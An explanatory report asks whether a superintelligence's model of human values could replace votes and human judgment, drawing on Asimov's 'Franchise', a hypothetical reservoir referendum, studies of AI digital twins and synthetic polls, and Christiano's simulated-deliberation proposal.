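# Whether a superintelligence's model of human values could replace human judgment

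## What the question is and what human judgment is for

A value model is an AI system's internal model of what people want, judge or would judge, which the system uses to predict their answers. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, might have a value model whose predictions are never wrong. Philosophers, political theorists and computer scientists disagree about whether a civilization with such an AI would still need to ask living people what they want, or whether the model could replace them as the source of the values the civilization acts on. Isaac Asimov explored a version of this question in fiction in 1955.

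In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise", the United States of 2008 no longer holds elections. A computer named Multivac picks one citizen as Voter of the Year, questions him, and works out from his answers how everybody else would have voted. On the blog TeachPrivacy, the law professor Daniel Solove quotes the story's explanation of how this came about. People grew impatient for results, so engineers built machines that compared the first few votes with votes from the same places in earlier years, and then a machine that needed only one voter. *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, in The Forward, adds that the government wanted to end partisan politics and wasteful spending. The voter is Norman Muller, a clerk from Indiana whose only qualification is that he is the most representative American. He spends three hours connected to the machine, and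 the only question he remembers afterwards is what he thinks of the price of eggs. He never names a candidate. The story ends with the declaration that the citizens have once more exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise".

Solove reads the story as a satire on faith in machines. He complains partly that predictions about people are unreliable, but that objection disappears if Multivac is always right and every office goes to the person the voters would have chosen. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) consider nearly this case in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They think announcing a perfectly predicted winner would not replace an election, because the outcome gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Whether they are right depends on what votes, and human judgments more generally, are for.

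### The reservoir

Suppose a town of 1,000 adults must decide whether to flood a valley to make a reservoir. The town runs short of water in dry summers, but forty of the adults live in the valley and would lose their homes. The council could hold a vote after three months of meetings and campaigning. An AI system with a value model of every resident offers to report the result this afternoon instead: 540 for flooding, 460 against. Assume the offer is honest and the forecast correct, so a vote in which all 1,000 took part would have produced exactly those numbers. The council has to decide whether to accept the report in place of the vote.

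### What "what people want" can mean

The AI in the example forecasts votes, but an AI that knew the residents well enough could report several other things that are, in some sense, what the town wants. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI meant to serve people and finds problems with each.

The simplest approach is for an AI to follow instructions, but following them literally can produce results the speaker didn't want. An AI told to end a town's water shortage might do so by disconnecting half the houses. An AI that does what the speaker meant avoids this problem, but people can form intentions in ignorance, or intend harm.

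Revealed preferences are preferences inferred from behavior. Residents who water their lawns through a drought might want plentiful water, or want green lawns, or not know about the drought. Gabriel reports the technical form of this problem, which researchers call degeneracy: any observed behavior would be optimal under many different reward functions (numerical descriptions of a goal), so the data alone cannot identify the right one. Behavior is also a poor guide to situations that seldom arise, such as a town flooding a valley. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less, so a valley tenant who has lost every earlier dispute with the council may not object to the flooding.

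Informed preferences, which Gabriel also calls ideal preferences, are what a person would want if they were rational and well informed. A resident who favors the reservoir because she expects it to halve her water bill might oppose it on learning that it won't. To find such preferences, the AI has to correct what it observes, and somebody has to decide how. Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that even a fully informed person who reasons well about means can want to hurt others.

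An AI could instead serve people's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, such as health, shelter or education. People agree fairly widely about these goods, but that does not tell the council how to weigh forty homes against everyone else's water. Finally, an AI could follow values, doing what it morally ought to do as the individual or the society defines it. A report on the town's values could include the valley's wildlife, or a principle against evicting anyone for the convenience of others. It would also raise the question of whose values count and who selects them. Gabriel concludes that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, and he does not think this requires identifying the true moral theory.

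So the council could receive a forecast of 540 to 460, a different count for informed preferences, and a finding that flooding breaks a principle most residents hold. All three could be accurate, and someone would still have to choose which report to base the decision on.

In this report, a preference is a state of favoring one option over another. People can have preferences they have never thought about, and others can sometimes detect them first. A judgment is a conclusion someone reaches about what is best or right. It usually rests on reasons, although the political theorists Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a gap remains between the judgments people make and the reasons they can give for them. An endorsement is a real person's own act of approving an option, principle or outcome at a particular time. It can go against the person's preference,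 as when a resident who loves the valley votes to flood it because her neighbors need water.

The difference between preference and endorsement is clearest when a machine speaks for someone. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) imagine a team lead, Maya, whose AI replica answers messages in her style and commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. Her coworkers take the messages as her own approval. A better replica would accept only deadlines that Maya would accept, which would remove most of the practical harm. But Maya still would not have approved those deadlines unless she had reviewed them or had told the replica to decide such things for her.

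### Three roles of judgment

When a host asks a guest whether she takes milk in her coffee, the guest's answer has an informing role, because it is evidence of a preference she already had. A host who has known her for years can pour the milk without asking, and nothing is lost. Judgments also have this role when they are evidence of what is good, as when a friend's opinion helps someone guess whether a film is worth seeing. An accurate prediction can plausibly fill the informing role completely, and if a machine's predictions are more accurate than people's own reports, they may fill it better than those reports do.

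Naming a child is different, because the parents' judgment helps determine what is best where no answer existed beforehand. Two parents may have a short list on which no name is better than the others, and when they pick Ruth, their choice makes it the right name. Their judgment has a settling role. A good enough predictor could have predicted the choice in advance, but the prediction would have been about what the parents were going to do, not about which name was already best. Philosophers disagree about whether acting on such a prediction is as good as letting the people choose, and about how many decisions resemble this one. Heidari and Mohseni think that setting research priorities does. On the account they take from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a community settles what counts as significant by deliberating about it, rather than by discovering fixed facts about its values.

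Suppose a woman would gladly lend her ladder to the man next door, and he knows it. If he takes the ladder while she is out, she may not mind, but he has taken it without permission. Her saying yes would have had an authorizing role, because it would have given him a right to take the ladder that he otherwise lacked. Even an accurate prediction seems to be only evidence that she would give permission, not permission itself. Prediction seems least able to fill this role, although close friends and siblings borrow from one another every day on the strength of such predictions, and some theories give real weight to hypothetical consent, the claim that someone would have agreed if asked.

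A vote on the reservoir would do all three jobs at once, which is one reason people argue past each other about replacing it. The council would learn from the count how residents feel. The vote might also settle a question that had been open, both for residents who had no view before the campaign and for the town as a whole. And it would give the council some claim to be acting with the town's authority when it evicts forty people. By assumption, the AI's report would inform the council just as well as the vote would, so the dispute is about the other two jobs.

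### Four kinds of substitute

Proposals to replace human answers differ in the kind of machine they would use. A statistical predictor estimates answers from records of past behavior and of similar people. Multivac and ordinary election forecasts are both examples.

A stand-in is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a person or a type of person would. A stand-in built from data about one person is called a digital twin. In *AI can't replace polling* (2025), the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris describes start-ups that already sell "AI polls" in which language models replace human interviewees. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes six models trained to predict the political preferences that people expressed during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The work was meant as a step toward agents that each citizen would control and that might one day vote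 on the citizen's behalf.

An emulation is a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. It would reach its answers by going through that person's reasoning, so unlike a forecast, it raises the question of whether the emulation is itself someone whose judgment counts.

Extrapolation to idealized values aims to identify what people would value with more information, time and reflection. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The other three substitutes succeed when they match what people would say now. An extrapolation is supposed to differ from what people would say now wherever they are mistaken, so nobody can test it simply by asking them. Deliberative polls, introduced by the political scientist James Fishkin, attempt something similar with living people. A representative sample studies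 and debates an issue, and the result is taken to show what the whole public would think if it had the same chance.

### The case for redundancy and the case against

People who would accept the AI's report can start by arguing that people are poor sources of their own values. Voters are ill-informed. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, collect evidence that typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children receive vaccines, overestimate extreme poverty, and get the direction of most long-term development trends wrong. People form political preferences from beliefs like these. They are also inconsistent, saying that they want honest and accurate AI systems but rewarding answers that flatter them. Kazeev and Phan direct this argument against training AI on aggregated preferences and do not propose to abolish voting, but the facts they cite apply to voters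 as much as to people who rate a chatbot's answers. Revel and Pénigaud, who oppose replacing votes with AI, grant that people often have no ready opinion to report and that a secret ballot can produce a different result from a public one.

Votes are also slow, and many people don't take part. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) puts average turnout in national and supranational elections in 2024 at 61%. At that rate, a real vote on the reservoir would record the views of 610 residents and miss 390, whereas the AI counts everybody. The AI could also report what the residents would think after a year spent studying hydrology and talking to the families in the valley. Anyone who still insisted on a ballot would then be asking the town to follow a hastier, less informed opinion instead of the one it would reach with more care. If a vote is a way to find out what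 people want or what is good for them, it is hard to see why a town should keep it once a better way exists.

Opponents deny that a vote is only an instrument, partly because there may be no collective will for the AI to read. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three candidates, which we can apply to the reservoir by making the options flooding, a pipeline and rationing. Four voters rank flooding first, the pipeline second and rationing last. Two rank the pipeline first, then rationing, then flooding. One ranks rationing first, then the pipeline, then flooding. If the option with the most first places wins, the town floods the valley. If each option gets two points for a first place and one for a second, the pipeline wins by nine points to eight. Even an AI that knew all seven rankings perfectly could not determine which option the group wants until somebody had chosen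 a rule. The AI's defenders can reply that the town already has a rule, a majority on a yes-or-no question, and that the AI merely applies it. But somebody also decided that the question would be yes or no, and a campaign is one of the times when residents can object to that decision.

The other part of the argument concerns authority. Revel and Pénigaud hold that consent to power requires rules whose workings are evident to everyone, and that counting ballots meets this condition but an AI's inferences do not. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people agree. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants judged a decision's legitimacy partly by whether they could see how it was made, and some suspected that the displayed vote percentages were not real. A superintelligence that could show its reasoning in a form anyone could check would answer much of this objection, but not Revel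 and Pénigaud's further worry, which grows as the machine improves. Voters authorize a government on conditions and can withdraw their support, but Revel and Pénigaud ask who would be qualified to resist a judgment that everyone deems superintelligent. Whoever speaks for a perfect representation of the people's will can also tell opponents that they are resisting what they themselves want.

Heidari and Mohseni take a less absolute position. They admit that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. They welcome AI systems that aggregate preferences and propose agendas, and they would let people delegate many routine choices. But they want people to keep setting the standards, to endorse what they adopt for reasons they can state, and to keep real authority to reject a proposal.

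For the forty residents of the valley, that authority is the practical issue. After a vote, they could demand a recount or campaign for another ballot, but they would seem to have no way to challenge a forecast that everyone knows is correct. A defender of the AI could answer that it serves them better than any ballot, because it can repeat the forecast every morning and will report it the day 41 of their neighbors change their minds.

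## Experiments on AI stand-ins for survey respondents

In the reservoir example, the council could rely on the AI's forecast because it was correct by assumption. Real systems for predicting people's answers make mistakes, and researchers have spent several years measuring how many and what kind. Most of their experiments use AI stand-ins for survey respondents.

Pollsters and market researchers have a practical interest in the results. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimate that only 0.5 to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them. A language model can fill in as many questionnaires as the buyer wants. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, mention one seller of simulated respondents that raised $100 million in February 2026. Similar methods appear in simulated group discussions,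 in software that predicts what an unconscious patient would choose, and in agents meant to vote on their owners' behalf. Surveys offer the cleanest test of these methods because researchers can ask the person and the model the same question and compare the answers.

### Building a stand-in

The quickest way to make a stand-in is to describe someone in a prompt. A researcher might tell the model that the respondent is a 46-year-old woman in Ohio with a college degree who leans Republican, then ask it to answer a survey question as she would. The model's answer is based on what it learned in training about people who fit that description. A thousand such descriptions, drawn to match the census, make a synthetic sample, which the researcher can weight and tabulate like an ordinary poll.

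Many experiments on digital twins use Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues collected. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four rounds, including 279 from personality tests, 85 that measured cognitive ability and 40 about prices. Researchers put most of a person's answers into a model's prompt, hold back the rest, and ask the model to predict them.

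Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, added interviews. They recruited 1,052 American adults to match the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant for their life story and following up on their answers. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then completed the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games.

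For each participant, the researchers built five stand-ins. One received only demographic facts and another a short self-description. The other three received the person's survey answers, the interview transcript, or both. The researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict and dropped survey questions that closely matched interview questions. Even so, the transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no job and therefore no supervisor at work.

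### Normalized accuracy

People don't always repeat their answers when they retake a survey, so perfect agreement is not a fair target for a twin. Researchers often report normalized accuracy, which is the rate at which a twin matches a person's answers divided by the rate at which that person repeats them later. A score of 1 means the twin matches the person's original answers as often as the person does when retaking the survey.

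Kinzinger and Hartmann report that the twins' raw accuracy on Twin-2K-500 was about 0.72 and their normalized accuracy was 0.88. This implies that participants matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time (0.72/0.88).

An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues also reported normalized accuracy. On the General Social Survey, it was 0.83 for twins built from interviews alone, 0.86 for twins built from interviews and survey answers, and 0.74 for stand-ins given only demographic facts. The scores were 0.80 on personality and 0.66 on the economic games. The current version uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and gives raw accuracy for the General Social Survey. The last column below shows those figures divided by the participants' own consistency.

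| Source of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The first row shows why normalized accuracy can mislead. A guesser who knew nothing about the individual participants and gave the most popular answer to every question would score 0.75. The stand-ins with demographic facts scored only slightly higher. On this survey, knowledge of individuals is reflected only in the range from 0.75 to 1, and the best twins covered about two-thirds of that range.

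In the economic games, where players divide money or contribute to a common fund, the extra information did not make the stand-ins more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, stand-ins built from interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Stand-ins built from demographic facts missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. The participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The stand-ins were more likely than the real players to choose whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

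### Answers that change within two weeks

Participants changed about one answer in five between the two rounds of the General Social Survey, which makes it harder to say what a twin should predict. Suppose a resident of the reservoir town says she favors flooding the valley, and two weeks later says she opposes it. She may have misread the question the first time, learned something in between, or never had a settled view and answered each time with whatever came to mind. Only a misreading would make one of her answers a plain mistake about her own opinion.

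A model could also predict a respondent's answers better than her own earlier answers do. Suppose that each day she has a 90% chance of saying yes and a 10% chance of saying no. Her answers on two different days will agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time, and dividing 90% by 82% gives a normalized accuracy of 1.10. The model will be a better guide to her usual opinion than a single answer from her, including the one she marks on a ballot.

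For the informing role of judgment, this favors the AI. A vote records where each resident stood on one day, and a model could show where they usually stand. But the argument works only if a resident has a usual opinion. If she is evenly torn and will decide only when she has to, she has no "actual judgment" on the reservoir yet, and a model can at most predict which way she will go.

### Averages without individuals

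Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much twins capture about individuals by splitting each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from that average. If residents rate the reservoir at 55 out of 100 on average and Rosa rates it at 80, her deviation is 25. A model that predicts 55 for everyone may come close for most residents, but its predictions contain no information about how Rosa differs from the average.

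Ahn and colleagues examined language models' predictions in four datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and an American election survey. After they subtracted the average answers, the predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the remaining variation. In all four datasets, using the other participants' average answer to predict each person's answer was more accurate than using the language model.

Ahn and colleagues checked whether people's deviations from the average are mostly random, which could help explain the models' errors. They used questions that Twin-2K-500 asked twice, about four weeks apart, and they estimate that 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, rather than a general habit of answering high or low. For example, Rosa might dislike most public spending and still love this reservoir. The language model recovered about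 a tenth of that question-specific information, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

Giving the model more information about each person helped only a little. In one of the four datasets, the share of variation explained rose from 0.1% with no description of the person to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. Fine-tuning (training the model further on human answers) made the spread of predictions in that dataset more realistic, but the model then captured less about how particular people answered particular questions.

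*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also tested twins from Twin-2K-500 in 19 new studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that accuracy was 0.748 for twins with a full record, 0.746 for stand-ins with 14 demographic facts, and 0.734 for a model with no information about the person.

These results seem at first to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose best twins beat the most common answer by more than 13 percentage points. The newer model and the interviews may explain some of the difference, but the choice of questions probably matters a great deal. The General Social Survey asks about subjects such as politics and religion, where a person's other opinions help predict their answers. Many of the questions put to the Twin-2K-500 participants come from behavioral experiments that have little to do with anything in their records. Within Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues found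 that the model captured far more about individuals on ten questions about support for policies than on 29 others. A vote on a reservoir is also a policy question, so the more favorable results are probably the better guide to it, provided that somebody has asked the residents about related topics.

Two other studies built twins from surveys designed for other purposes. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same people repeatedly for decades, and predicted 500 participants' answers to 183 questions. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, but this measure gives partial credit for near misses, so it is not comparable with the exact matches in the table above. The correlation between twins and people on each question is more informative, because it shows whether the twins of people with high answers also gave high answers. It reached 0.59, compared with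 about 0.20 in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The German panel asks about jobs, families and household equipment, and many of those answers constrain one another.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used AI "twins" of people in a Dutch survey panel to predict their later answers from earlier ones. When the twins had access to relevant past answers, the overall distribution of their answers came much closer to the real one. The share of individual answers they matched exactly on the panel's core questions rose much less, from 48% with no personal information to 54% at best. The researchers also sorted the people and the twins separately into groups with similar answers, and in nearly every version of the experiment the two groupings agreed no better than chance. The twins were least accurate for people with rare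 patterns of answers. In a vote on flooding the valley, the forty adults who live there could easily be such people.

### Saving interviews

An imperfect digital twin of a respondent may still be useful to a researcher if it lets her interview fewer people. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) define this property, which they call statistical substitutability, as the extent to which a system's predictions can reduce the number of human answers needed for a valid estimate of a particular quantity, such as average support for a policy.

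The method they build on uses both people and twins. A researcher interviews a small sample of people, compares their answers with their twins' answers, and uses the average difference to correct the predictions for everyone she didn't interview. This removes any constant bias, so twins that overstate everybody's support by ten points can still be useful. But the correction can't add information about who differs from whom. If someone took a perfect forecast for 1,000 residents and shuffled the predictions among them, the total would still be exactly right, but each prediction would be unrelated to the resident it was attached to, so the forecast would not reduce the number of interviews needed.

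In the simplest case, a researcher wants to estimate an average, has twins for a very large population and weights their predictions in the best way. The twins then reduce the number of interviews required by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 0.2 saves 4% of the interviews, and the best correlation in the German study, 0.59, would save about 35%.

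Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with Twin-2K-500. They found that the AI "twins" standing in for respondents could reproduce average effects but showed little about who departed from the average. Newer models and fuller personal records improved some measures of performance but did not reliably reduce the number of interviews needed. Checking the twins against small samples of people often failed to produce stable gains. Wang and colleagues conclude that resembling people is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing the number of people a researcher has to ask.

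### Tests against polls and elections

Two polling organizations have compared synthetic samples with their own surveys, and both have reasons to prefer human respondents. Verasight, which published the report by Morris and colleagues, sells surveys of human panels, so it would lose business if synthetic samples worked. The Pew Research Center is a nonprofit, but it has built its reputation on interviewing people.

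Morris and colleagues describe four experiments. In the first, they gave a model the demographic traits and party identity of 1,500 real respondents. The model's estimate of President Trump's approval was off by about four points, but on a question about loosening local zoning rules to build more homes, it put the wrong side ahead. The third experiment covered 52 questions on politics and other subjects, such as health care, education and technology, and the average error was 14.5 points.

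For the fourth experiment, the researchers tried to build the strongest system they could, which they called THESEUS. They drew 1,000 profiles of adult citizens from census data. The census doesn't record political opinions, so they used statistical models, trained on about 15,000 real interviews, to guess each profile's party, ideology and past vote. They then gave the profiles to GPT-5.4 and asked it how likely each person was to choose each answer to each of 16 questions.

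THESEUS missed by 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress and by 2.1 points on Trump's approval, about as close as a second real poll would come. Its errors were much larger on less familiar subjects, at 11 points on a question about the federal budget and 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. The average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points. Morris and colleagues attribute more than half of this error to the guessed political traits and the rest to the language model. Using 5,000 profiles instead of 500 reduced the average error by only a tenth of a point, because a larger sample repeats the same mistakes.

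Pollsters have published thousands of results on the questions that THESEUS handled best, so the model may have learned the answers in training. A model can't have learned the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the same three researchers used a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, to forecast 14 Senate races five weeks before the vote. The synthetic forecasts missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, and averages of real polls from the same day missed by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The synthetic forecasts picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polls picked 10.

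The synthetic forecasts overestimated Republicans by an average of 5.7 points, and the polls by 3.8. Subtracting each method's average lean would leave errors of about 6.0 and 5.1 points, so roughly half of the polls' advantage in accuracy came from their smaller lean toward Republicans. Fourteen races in one year are a small test, because a national swing that both methods miss will affect most of them.

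Pew's findings were negative too. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that synthetic surveys did a poor job of estimating public opinion and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

### Groups pushed apart and groups pulled together

The two organizations seem to contradict each other on the differences between groups. Smith (2026), in a companion page titled *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Morris and colleagues found that THESEUS pulled every party group toward an even split, making Democrats and Republicans look too similar. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Some of these errors cancelled out in the national totals,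 so a forecast can look reasonably accurate while misrepresenting both parties.

Both patterns could arise because the two systems turn uncertain guesses into answers differently. Suppose that 70% of the reservoir town's renters and 40% of its homeowners favor flooding, and that a model's only information about each resident is whether they rent or own. If each stand-in has to give a single answer, the best guess is yes for every renter and no for every owner, so the real 30-point gap becomes 100 points. If the model gives probabilities instead, it can report 70% and 40%. But if it hedges by moving each number halfway toward 50%, it will report 60% and 45%, and the gap will shrink to 15 points.

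THESEUS asked for probabilities. It also used political traits that separate statistical models had estimated, so some of its Democrats were probably labeled as conservatives or Trump voters, which would pull their predicted opinions toward the middle. When each stand-in gives a single answer based largely on its group, one would expect near-universal answers like those Pew found.

Other studies suggest that models rely too much on group labels when they have little other information. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes. They did markedly worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Changing the order of the facts about respondents could shift the overall estimates by ten points or more. In the study by Park and colleagues,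 the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among people, 0.57 among stand-ins given demographic facts, and 0.38 among twins given interviews and survey answers.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) reports that three leading models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. These inconsistencies are a reason to doubt that pollsters could measure the distortion once and correct every group difference with a single adjustment. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. They were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work than for other people.

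Giving stand-ins more information about individuals seems to reduce the differences in accuracy between groups. Park and colleagues found that the gap between education groups was 6.9 points for stand-ins given demographic facts and 2.7 points for those given interviews and survey answers. The participants' own consistency in answering differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so the better-informed stand-ins were no more uneven than the people themselves.

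### Skewed errors in the reservoir vote

A council choosing between a forecast and a vote mostly needs to know which side will win. A model's accuracy about individuals is a poor guide to whether it will predict the winning side.

Suppose 520 of the town's 1,000 residents (52%) favor flooding, and the model misclassifies 10% of the people on each side. It counts 52 supporters as opponents and 48 opponents as supporters, so its forecast is 520 − 52 + 48 = 516, or 51.6%. The model is wrong about 100 people but predicts the right winner because its errors almost cancel out.

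Now suppose a second model misclassifies 10% of supporters but only 2% of opponents. It still counts 52 supporters as opponents, but it counts only about 10 opponents as supporters. The forecast is therefore 478 supporters, or 47.8%, and the council keeps the valley dry against the wishes of the majority. This model was right about roughly 94% of residents, compared with 90% for the first, yet it got the result wrong. The same error rates would also reverse the larger majority from the original example, 540 to 460, by turning 540 supporters into a forecast of 495.

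If a share *s* of the town favors the proposal and the model misreads a fraction *a* of supporters and *b* of opponents, it predicts support of *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*. The forecast is exactly right only when *sa* equals (1 − *s*)*b*, which happens when the model misreads as many supporters as opponents. The experiments give little reason to expect that, because stand-ins are less accurate for some kinds of people than for others, and supporters and opponents of a reservoir would differ in age, income and attachment to the valley.

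The council could correct the second model's forecast by interviewing 100 randomly chosen residents, comparing their answers with the model's predictions, and adjusting the forecast by the average difference. The corrected forecast would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. An ordinary poll would need about 320 interviews to match that. A twin that is right 94% of the time could therefore save the council a good deal of work, but only if the council keeps asking people. With a majority as thin as 52%, even the corrected forecast would often be too uncertain to determine the winner.

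### What a stronger model could add

A superintelligence would presumably predict people better than any of these systems, and the experiments suggest where the improvement could come from. Ahn and colleagues found that language models missed a great deal of stable information about individuals, some of which was already in the records used to make the twins. A simple regression on those records explained two to three times as much of the variation between people as the twins did. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, but a superintelligence serving a whole town could have that advantage too.

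Bigger and newer models have not brought steady progress so far. The normalized accuracy of Park and colleagues' twins rose from 0.86 to 0.92 between versions of the study, although the change of model may not be the only reason. Morris and colleagues found that newer models did not improve their synthetic polls, and Wang and colleagues found no reliable savings in interviews. These results apply to present methods, most of which use a general-purpose language model to guess a person's answers from some text about them. They don't show how much a far more intelligent system could infer from the same text, or from years of someone's messages and purchases.

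These experiments also don't set a firm upper limit on how well a machine could predict people's answers. Ahn and colleagues count 38.8% of the variation as noise because it reflects answers that changed between two surveys about four weeks apart. Some of those changes probably came from careless answering, but others may have had causes, such as a news story or a family argument, that a system with enough data could have taken into account. Further experiments can test whether the information is there and whether a machine can extract it, and it would be unwise to assume that scores will stay near today's level.

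These experiments cannot test whether an answer extracted from a model of human values would carry any authority. All of them treat what the person said as correct and grade the AI's prediction against it, and no decision in any of them depended on that prediction.

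## Simulated deliberation by emulations and language models

The surveys in these experiments recorded what people thought at the time. A resident of the reservoir town might conclude something different after a year of studying hydrology and talking to the families in the valley. But hardly anyone has left a record of thinking about one question for that long, so there is little data for training a statistical predictor. Some proposals therefore simulate the thinking. The simulation starts with the person as she is now, gives her evidence and arguments, and uses whatever conclusion she reaches.

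A simulation could also show how people reached their conclusions. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, describe how this might give a government a preview of which arguments would come up, which groups might align and how opinions would change.

### Christiano's simulated person

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) worked out an unusually exact version of the idea. The paper formalizes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", the strategy of giving an AI a procedure that determines its values instead of a list of them. Christiano's procedure is a thought experiment in which one person gets unlimited time and computing power.

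The definition starts with detailed brain scans of a real person and specifies a search through possible mathematical models of a brain for one that explains the scans. Nobody has to carry out this search, because the definition only needs to fix which model it would find. The definition then adds an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and no time limit, which is easy to describe mathematically although nobody could build it. The simulated person sits at this computer and can run any program.

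In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his summary of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, Christiano expects that the person would first create pleasant surroundings and a community to work with, perhaps of emulations of himself and others. Together they could spend as long as they liked on ethics, psychology or the design of safe AI. At the end they would output a single number, and the real AI's only goal would be to make that number as high as possible.

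The number depends on what the AI does because the simulated people have enough computing power to work out how the AI behaves. They can then output a high number if they approve and a low one if they don't. An AI deciding whether to flood the valley would work out which choice would lead these people, after deliberating, to report the higher number.

The AI only has to reason about how the simulation would turn out, not run it, much as someone can tell that a kind friend would condemn torture without reproducing her thoughts. At first the AI might know only a few obvious things about the number, and it could learn more as it became more capable.

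Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Readers of the LessWrong summary found many ways for the simulated person to go wrong. One suggested that someone shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would allow a comfortable life with company. But the same power would let the person create endless pleasures and put off the question forever. Another reader doubted that one person could organize a society of emulations without anyone's values drifting, including his own. Christiano pointed out that a person who discovered he was hypothetical might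 change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

Another objection was that an early AI might be unable to interpret its own goal if that goal were a formula built on brain scans, even though any human reader could guess that the simulated person would oppose torture. Christiano answered that the AI could notice how well people predict one another and draw on their understanding, or ask them. Living people would then inform the AI about what the simulated person would say. A superintelligence with a better model of people than they have themselves would no longer need this help.

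### A citizens' assembly without a discussion

Nobody can build Christiano's simulated person, but researchers can ask language models to play citizens. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used these simulated citizens to change another model's preferences. They had found that language models' choices between outcomes were fairly consistent and sometimes disturbing. GPT-4o, for example, valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The researchers wanted to replace such preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations.

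The researchers wrote 12,746 questions, each asking which of two outcomes was preferable. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a national carbon tax. For each question, they drew six profiles from American census data, with facts such as age, occupation and income, and randomly made each person a Democrat or a Republican. A large model, Llama 3.3, then voted as each of the six. If four chose the carbon tax, the assembly's preference for it was 4/6, or about 67%. The researchers trained a smaller model to match these percentages on about 10,200 of the questions. On the remaining questions, training raised the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%.

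The experiment shows that training can give a model preferences that carry over to new questions. It provides little evidence about deliberation, because the six citizens voted separately, without discussion. Six votes are also a noisy measure of even a simulated public. If 60% of all possible citizens would choose the tax, a group of six will split evenly 28% of the time and favor the other option 18% of the time.

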